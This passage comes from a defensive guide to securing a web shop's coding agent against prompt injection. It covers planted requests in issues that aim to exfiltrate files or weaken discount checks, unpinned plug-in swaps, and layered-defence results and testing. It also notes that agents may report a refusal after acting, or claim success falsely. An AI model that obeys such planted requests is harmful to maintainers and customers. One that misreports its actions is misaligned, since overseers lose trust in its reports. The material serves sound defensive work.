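CaMeL follows a fifth pattern, in which the model writes a program before reading any outside data. The sixth pattern removes the user's prompt once the system has acted on it, mainly to protect a chatbot's operator against direct injection.

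The action selector would have prevented the leak of environment variables, the worst result in the replayed GitHub attacks, because a model that can only choose a label cannot send data anywhere. Attackers could still get the model to mislabel their own issues, but a maintainer can correct that in seconds.

For a full coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare three designs. Asking users to confirm sensitive actions burdens them and misses harm hidden in the code. Allowing only trusted documentation and code is safer but rules out much of what developers use. Strict formatting, such as limiting each function name to 30 characters, is the safest, but the agent loses the explanations and examples that often make documentation useful.

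Strict formatting also works better for a library than for a bug report. A form could reduce the stranger's report to a page, an error code and a version number, but the maintainer's agent might need the description of how the discount was applied twice. The shop would then have to let the agent read the report as written and rely on the sandbox, the narrow token and a check of the finished change.

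### Checks on the finished change

Permissions protect least against attacks that put insecure code in the project, because the agent is supposed to write code. The maintainers have to check the code itself for harm, and they can automate much of this work.

The simplest check compares the change with the request. A repair to the discounts should affect the checkout code and its tests. A short program can list the changed files and hold the pull request for review if they include the login code, a settings file or the list of libraries. This sometimes delays a legitimate change, and it misses harmful code in a file that the repair had to change.

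Static analysis can find risky code, such as a database query built by concatenating a customer's input or a function that passes text to the command line. Some scanners are designed for generated code, including one in Meta's LlamaFirewall. Developers have to sort out the false alarms, and scanners have difficulty detecting missing code. For example, they have no general way to tell that a shop's refund page should first check who is requesting the refund.

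Secret scanning looks for text that resembles a password or key, so it can stop an agent from publishing one in a commit. It helps less with a planted key like the one in Bouras and colleagues' example. If the source file already contained a signing key, the file looks much the same after the attacker's key replaces it.

Dependency checks compare the project's libraries with lists of known flaws and malicious packages. A newly published package won't be on any list, so the team should also require a maintainer to approve every new library. This approval step would catch a planted import before a developer installs the library, provided the check covers the source code as well as the official list of libraries.

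Tests cover only what their writers thought to check, so they can miss an injection. Bouras and colleagues found that, without added limits, the injected action ran in 47 of 75 runs, but only three runs failed to finish with a passing test suite. At least 44 of the 47 compromised runs therefore passed every test, so the tests could have exposed at most three, or about 6%. Like most projects' tests, these were not designed to look for side effects.

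Human review can catch faults that no tool has a rule for, but it takes the most time, and it leads to the same fatigue as approval when an agent produces more changes than people can read. The maintainers can ask for small pull requests and read the agent's changes to the tests first, because a weakened test can hide a fault in the code.

### A repair that passes every check

A flaw can get through all of these checks if it looks like ordinary code and breaks a rule that only the shop knows. Suppose the agent proposes this repair for the doubled discount:

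```python
def apply_discount(total, code, used_codes):
    if code.upper() == "SPRING" and code not in used_codes:
        used_codes.add(code)
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

The change affects only the expected file and contains no risky function, secret or new library. A test that enters "SPRING" twice passes, because the function refuses the second attempt. But the function accepts the discount code in any capitalization and remembers only the exact spelling entered, so a customer who enters "SPRING" and then "spring" gets the discount twice.

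Six letters allow 64 such spellings. Someone who tried them all would pay 0.9⁶⁴ of the price, or about 12 pence on a £100 order.

An honest programmer could easily make this mistake, so the reviewer can't tell whether the agent erred or followed a planted instruction. Either way, the function should convert the discount code to capitals once, before comparing or storing anything, and a new test should try different spellings. A limit outside the function would help even if everyone missed the fault. If the payment system refused any discount above 20%, the shop could never lose more than a fifth of an order's price.

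### Plugin4Shell: a version check that was missing

Plug-ins, which add tools and instructions to a coding agent, need the same care as libraries. Red Hat (2026) warns that no part of a Claude Code plug-in runs in a sandbox and that every part has the user's full permissions. Repeating an installation may also bring in newer code.

Plug-in marketplaces guard against this by pinning. A reviewer approves one version, and the marketplace records its commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies an exact snapshot of the code. The agent should then install only that snapshot.

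In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI installed pinned versions of plug-ins. The agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell*. The owner of a plug-in's repository could therefore replace approved code with malicious code without the user clicking on anything, and the agent would report a normal installation.

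A one-line fix makes the agent check which version of the plug-in is on the disk after fetching it, and stop if that version differs from the pinned one. Anthropic included the fix in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. By 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, no marketplace can fix the flaw, so users have to update the agent.

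The web shop's maintainers should check their agents' version numbers and remove plug-ins from any agent without a fix. They can also test pinning directly. If the installed plug-in is still a Git repository, `git rev-parse HEAD` prints the hash of the version on the disk, which they can compare with the hash the marketplace approved.

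## Combining the defences and testing the whole

The web shop can now protect its repair agent with a phrase list, a trained detector, a resistant model, a sandbox and checks on the finished change. In a layered defence like this, one safeguard can stop or limit an attack that another has missed. Layering helps less when the safeguards often miss the same attacks, and each added safeguard can also interfere with legitimate work.

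### One harmful issue, layer by layer

Suppose the shop runs the agent in its own sandbox, behind a gateway it controls. The stranger's report of the doubled discount is accurate, but it contains two planted requests worded as steps in the repair. One is to send a settings file to an outside address. The other is to change the checkout code so that anyone can use the staff discount. A maintainer assigns the issue to the agent without noticing either request.

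| Layer | What it works from | What it can stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | The issue's text | Copied attacks with stock phrases | Both requests, which contain none |
| Trained detector | The same text, in pieces | Text that resembles known injections | Requests that read like repair work |
| The model's training | The whole prompt | Requests that clearly conflict with the maintainer's | Requests that seem to serve the repair |
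| Judge of the agent's actions | The maintainer's request and the planned step | The upload, which has nothing to do with discounts | The code change, which seems to belong |
| Sandbox and permissions | The tool call | The upload, because the address isn't on the allowed list | The code change, because the agent may edit the checkout |
| Automatic checks | The changed files and test results | Risky functions, new libraries, leaked keys | A missing check on who may use a discount |
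| Maintainer's review | The change and knowledge of the shop | The missing check, if the maintainer notices it | Whatever the maintainer overlooks |
| Limit in the payment system | The price of the order | Discounts above 20% | Smaller losses |

The phrase list, the detector and the model all work from text the stranger wrote, so careful wording may get both requests past them. The upload then fails at the sandbox, however convincing the issue was. The code change reaches a pull request, where the best chance of stopping it is a maintainer who knows that only staff may use that discount.

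The blocked upload can help here, but only if the sandbox reports it to the maintainer. A maintainer who knows that the agent tried to send a file to a strange address will read the agent's pull request much more suspiciously. If the sandbox blocks the call silently, the maintainer may approve the code change as routine.

### Calculating the combined rate

Suppose the phrase list misses 50% of attacks, the detector misses 20%, and the model obeys 5%. (These figures are invented.) If the failures are independent, the combined rate is the product:

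```
0.50 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%
```

Failures are independent if an attack that gets past one layer is no more or less likely than any other to get past the next. The failures here may well not be independent. If every attack that passes the detector also passes the phrase list, the list stops nothing that the detector misses, and the rate doubles to 1%. In the worst case, both filters miss every attack that the model obeys, and the rate is 5%, the same as if the shop had no filters.

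An attacker can also try more than once. The chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts at 0.5% is:

```
1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 0.63
```

| How the failures overlap | Successes per 1,000 attacks | Chance of a success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 5 | 63% |
| Everything that passes the detector also passes the list | 10 | 87% |
| Both filters also miss every attack the model obeys | 50 | More than 99.9% |

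Real attempts aren't fully independent either, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports success rates of about 0.1% on a single attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. The formula gives almost 10% for 100 attempts.

### Why layers that read the same text fail together

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does a similar multiplication and then gives reasons to distrust it. An input that fools one model is likely to fool a judge from the same model family. Two classifiers that can't parse a language in an unfamiliar script will both miss an attack written in it. The web shop would have this problem if its phrase list and its detector both covered only English.

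Using products from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier research that found shared errors among models from different vendors. It traces study of the problem back to Knight and Leveson, who measured how often separately developed versions of a program failed on the same inputs.

The same paper describes a study of safeguards against jailbreaks. In all fifteen pairs of safeguards that the study could measure, the two tended to fail on the same attacks, and more attacks got past the combined layers than multiplying their individual failure rates predicted. Almost all of this association disappeared once the comparison accounted for each attack's difficulty. This suggests that the safeguards had few specific weaknesses in common, and that some attacks were hard for all of them to stop. The shop is still at risk, because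 an attacker who keeps revising will end up with attacks of that kind.

A detector's failures are not always correlated with the model's, however. In tests of two production detectors, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that attacks worked on the target model 39% to 44% of the time if the detector had missed them and 37% to 46% of the time if it had caught them. Multiplying the detector's miss rate by the attack success rate would therefore have given roughly the share of attacks that got past both. But the detectors still missed 53% to 68% of the attacks that worked on the model.

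A permission limit adds more because it doesn't depend on the text. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) uses the term "prompt-robust" for a defence in which injected text can't change the decision to authorise an action. If the sandbox forbids the upload, it blocks the 200th attempt just as it blocks the first, however the issue is worded.

An attacker who learns the agent's permission limits will ask for something they allow, so it makes little sense to give those limits a miss rate and multiply it with the others. The maintainers should instead list the harmful actions that the permissions still allow, and use the combined miss rate of the other defences to estimate how often an attacker could trigger one.

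### LlamaFirewall: a detector, a judge and a code scanner

Meta's LlamaFirewall is one of the few combined defences with published results for its parts and for the whole. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a final layer of defence and reports that Meta uses it in production. It combines the detector Prompt Guard 2 with AlignmentCheck, which judges the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and CodeShield, which scans the code the agent writes.

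Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* explains why a coding agent needs the code scanner as well as the text detector. In its example, the agent finds a popular database query on the web and copies it, although the query joins user input directly to the SQL. The text detector has nothing to find because nobody has planted malicious instructions, but CodeShield can reject the query and make the agent try again.

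Vaughan (2026), in *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI*, gives these results from AgentDojo, the test of office agents:

| Safeguards | Attack success | Share of the undefended rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 43% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 16% |
| Combined | 1.75% | 10% |

If the detector and the judge had failed independently, about 7% of the successful attacks would have got past both, for a combined rate of 1.2%. If the detector had caught nothing that the judge missed, the rate would have stayed at 2.9%. The measured rate was 1.75%, so the detector caught some attacks that the judge missed, but fewer than it would have if their failures were independent. The difference between 1.2% and 1.75% could come from a few attacks.

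Vaughan attributes the combined result to all three parts, but according to a summary of the paper by Chennabasappa and colleagues, it came from the detector and the judge alone. The second account is more plausible because AgentDojo's tasks give a code scanner little to examine. In a separate test on labelled code, 96% of CodeShield's alarms were correct, and it found 79% of the insecure examples, so about one in five would still reach the maintainers' review.

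The combination also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 47.7% to 42.7%, a loss of about one in ten of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. In another test, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases.

All of these attacks came from fixed sets, so the 1.75% is weak evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who adapts. Chennabasappa and colleagues also call AlignmentCheck experimental. Codex can run such checks before or after each tool call, and Vaughan suggests running AlignmentCheck afterwards because it is slow. That is acceptable for an edit that somebody can undo, but a command that sends data out has to be checked before it runs.

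### Combinations measured in 2026

Newer studies include code and coding agents. *CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks on the comments, names and text strings in source code. The first looks for override and role-switching phrases and signs such as invisible characters. In the second, a small local model searches for improbable sequences of tokens. The third replaces a suspicious item with a neutral one and measures how much the local model's answer changes. The coding model then receives a copy of the code in which the flagged items have been removed or neutralised.

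| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.11% | 7.72% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 18.32% | 5.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.14% | 8.28% |

Roughly a third of the successful attacks still worked, even with three quite different checks reading the same code. The cleaning also reduced the share of correct solutions to a set of short Python exercises by about 6 percentage points, and exact matches in a code completion test by almost 33 points. When attackers knew the design, the system's detection score fell from 0.82 to between 0.62 and 0.74.

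In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) placed four checks on actions between the agent OpenClaw and its tools: a list of safe commands, 35 patterns for risky ones, a model acting as judge, and human approval. Depending on which of six models it used, the agent withstood 17% to 83% of 47 attacks without these checks and 19% to 92% with them. The checks stopped at most eight attacks that had got past a model's own defences. The choice of model made a much larger difference, so added layers are unlikely to make up for a weak model.

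The most thorough comparison, *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested 65 arrangements of 13 defences, mostly on AgentDojo. The undefended agent let through 13.3% of attacks. Pairs of defences that only altered or filtered text let through 7.1% on average, while pairs that combined a text defence with a restriction or check on tool calls let through 1.7%. This is good evidence for including at least one defence that acts on something other than the text.

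Adding more layers did not reliably improve the result.

| Defences | Harmless tasks completed | Fixed attacks succeeded | Tailored attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 14% to 44%, depending on the set |
| Markers around outside text, restricted tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Check on tool calls, cleaning of tool results | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11% |
| Spotlighting, two kinds of cleaning, check on tool calls | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8% |

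No fixed attack succeeded against the arrangement with four defences, mainly because the agent hardly worked. It completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks. Attacks tailored to the whole arrangement succeeded as often against it as against the much simpler pair in the second row.

Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failed tasks to interactions between the defences. In one task, Spotlighting added a marker to a file's ID number, and the agent then asked for a file that didn't exist. In another, the marker made a short title long enough for the cleaning step to examine. That step deleted the word "Help" as a suspected command, so the agent wrote only part of the title. Recording where each piece of cleaned text came from raised the completion rate from 5% to 35%.

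The web shop should therefore leave file names, identifiers and the maintainer's request unchanged, and check what each layer passes to the next. Most of the evidence comes from office tasks. In a smaller test that included code, the successful pair of defences did no better against attacks than the undefended agent, but each arrangement faced only 20 attacks, so a 5% success rate means that one attack succeeded.

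*AutoDojo* (2026) tested a resistant model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, combined with the detector PIGuard. The combination stopped every fixed attack, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. It also completed 54.4% of harmless tasks instead of 89.5%.

### Testing the whole system

The maintainers should test a complete copy of the system, with the same gateway, model and permissions but invented customers. They can use fake passwords in place of the real ones and an outside address they control. A successful attack then does no damage and leaves clear evidence.

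The maintainers should test harmless tasks first, because testing attacks on a system that can't repair the shop isn't worthwhile. They can rerun 30 old repairs whose correct results they know, with and without the added layers. If a repair fails only with the layers on, removing the layers one at a time will usually identify the cause. They should then repeat the repairs with an attack present and record whether the agent completes the real task.

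An agent that completes few tasks can look secure if only the attack success rate is reported. In *AgentDojo* (2024), attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against the model Command-R+ and 48% of the time against GPT-4o. Without an attack, however, Command-R+ completed only 25% of its tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-4o.

Next, the shop can run fixed regression tests after every update to the model, the agent or a safeguard, using OWASP's strings, the 43 attacks from GitHub and any attack from its own logs. A new failure shows that an update has made something worse. A perfect score is less informative. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) achieved the lowest possible attack rate on four public tests with one simple defence between the agent and its tools, so those tests can't show whether a more elaborate defence is any better.

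The shop then needs people who try to break the system. They should have written permission naming the test systems and the allowed actions. They should know the phrase list, the detector and the system's permissions, and be free to revise an attack after each failure. Nasr and colleagues found that stacked detectors fail against attackers like these. In Chen and colleagues' study, an automated search limited to five attempts per task got past every arrangement of defences it tried.

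Testers should keep every text that gets past one layer and run it through each of the other layers separately. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) used this method on jailbreaks. If 40 texts get past the detector and 38 of them also get past the phrase list, the list adds almost no protection against these testers beyond what the detector provides.

The testers should also repeat each attack, then report the number of attempts and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Suppose they make 50 attempts in each of 20 scenarios and succeed ten times, all in one scenario. The success rate per attempt is 1%, but the shop has a serious weakness to repair in that scenario, while its defences held in the other 19.

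Testers should judge harm by what the agent changed, because its answer can be misleading. It may refuse in its reply after it has run the command, or say that it obeyed when the tool call failed.

| Where to look | What to compare before and after |
|---|---|
| Project | Files, branches, settings, tests |
| Rest of the test machine | New files, running programs, files in the home folder |
| Network log | Addresses contacted, data sent |
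| Database | Rows changed, queries run |
| GitHub and other services | Labels, comments, any use of the fake passwords |

Counting changes isn't enough to identify harm, since the repair itself changes files. Chen and colleagues also counted the attacked runs in which the agent made a call that could change something. For the pair with restricted tools, this happened in 47.9% of attacked runs, although only 0.4% of the attacks achieved their aim. Much of that activity was probably legitimate. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by listing the changes the task requires before each test and treating any others as possible harm.

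Two further tests don't need an attack. The maintainers should rerun their check of the sandbox's limits, and they should switch off the detector while the agent is working to see whether the gateway forwards text unchecked. Some gateways may do this, and the shop should know whether its own does before the detector fails.

### What to log and how to respond

David C advises builders to work out what normal use looks like and how an attacker might corrupt the system, and then to log enough to recognise suspicious activity. This may include the model's full input and output, as well as its use of tools. For a layered system, the log should give each task a number and record under it:

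- the source of each outside text
- every layer's version and decision
- the text before and after any layer that alters it
- each tool call, including refused ones, and its result
- who approved an action, and the exact command they saw

With this record, a maintainer can follow a harmful change back to the issue that caused it. The text before and after each layer also helps the maintainer find faults like the altered file number. This log needs the same access limits as the filter's log.

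The response should depend on how far an attack has got. When attacks are rare, most matches in the text are false alarms, so stopping all work for each one would be excessive. A blocked upload deserves a much faster reaction.

| Alarm | Immediate response | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase match or high detector score | Let a low-risk task continue and read the text later | The agent's next tool calls, other issues from the account |
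| Refused call that the task didn't need | Pause the task | What the agent had read just before, the rest of its changes |
| Unexpected change to a file or setting | Stop the agent and save the log | Other tasks that read the same text, programs that use the file |
| Data sent to an unknown address | Stop the agent and cancel its tokens | Everything the agent could read, and whether customers are affected |

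Some agents automate part of this. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), Claude Code counts refused actions in each session and goes back to asking the user after a certain number. In the shop, the counter should pause only the task concerned, because if it stopped every agent, a stranger could halt the shop's repairs by opening a few suspicious issues.

Before work resumes, maintainers should remove the planted text from the issue, the saved conversation and any rule file an agent copied it into. Starting a new session is safer than telling the agent to ignore the text in the old one. Maintainers should also replace any password the agent could have leaked, restore changed files from a trusted version and add the attack to the regression tests.

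They should also be careful about asking an agent to investigate alarms, because the log contains the stranger's text, which can carry an injection. An agent that summarises alarms should have no access to the shop's code or passwords.

### Deploying, restricting or declining

For each agent, the maintainers can start with the worst action on their list of permitted harms. They then need to know whether they could undo it and how often an attack is likely to succeed. At a combined success rate of 0.5%, 20 independent attempts a year would give about a 10% chance of at least one success. That risk may be acceptable for wrong labels on issues but not for the loss of customers' addresses.

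| Use in the web shop | Worst permitted result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling new issues from a fixed list | Wrong labels | Deploy |
| Answering managers' questions from order totals only | A misleading summary | Deploy, and check important figures |
| Repairing code in a sandbox, with a maintainer's review | A flaw that the reviewer misses | Restrict to code away from login and payment at first |
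| Reading error reports on a maintainer's laptop | Theft of the maintainer's passwords and keys | Decline, and move the work to a sandbox |
| Sending refunds in response to customers' emails | Money paid to a thief | Decline |

Test results can change a decision in the middle of this table. If the testers never get a harmful change past the reviewer, the shop can let the repair agent work on more of the code. If reviewers regularly miss planted flaws, a lower attack rate in the next model's system card is a poor reason to continue.

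A long record of failed attacks shouldn't decide whether a model is used where an injection could do irreversible damage. Willison (2026), commenting on a case with 6,000 failed attempts, considers newer models much harder to attack but still advises against using them in production where an injection could do such damage. Even if those attempts were independent and typical, they would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.05%, and a more skilled attacker might do better.

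David C tells organisations to treat injection as a residual risk, one that remains after every safeguard. Somebody with authority over the shop therefore has to accept that risk, and should see the list of permitted harms first. If the shop can't tolerate the risk for refunds, it should consider doing without a language model, as he advises. An ordinary form could check the order number and the amount paid, and send the money only to the card the customer used.
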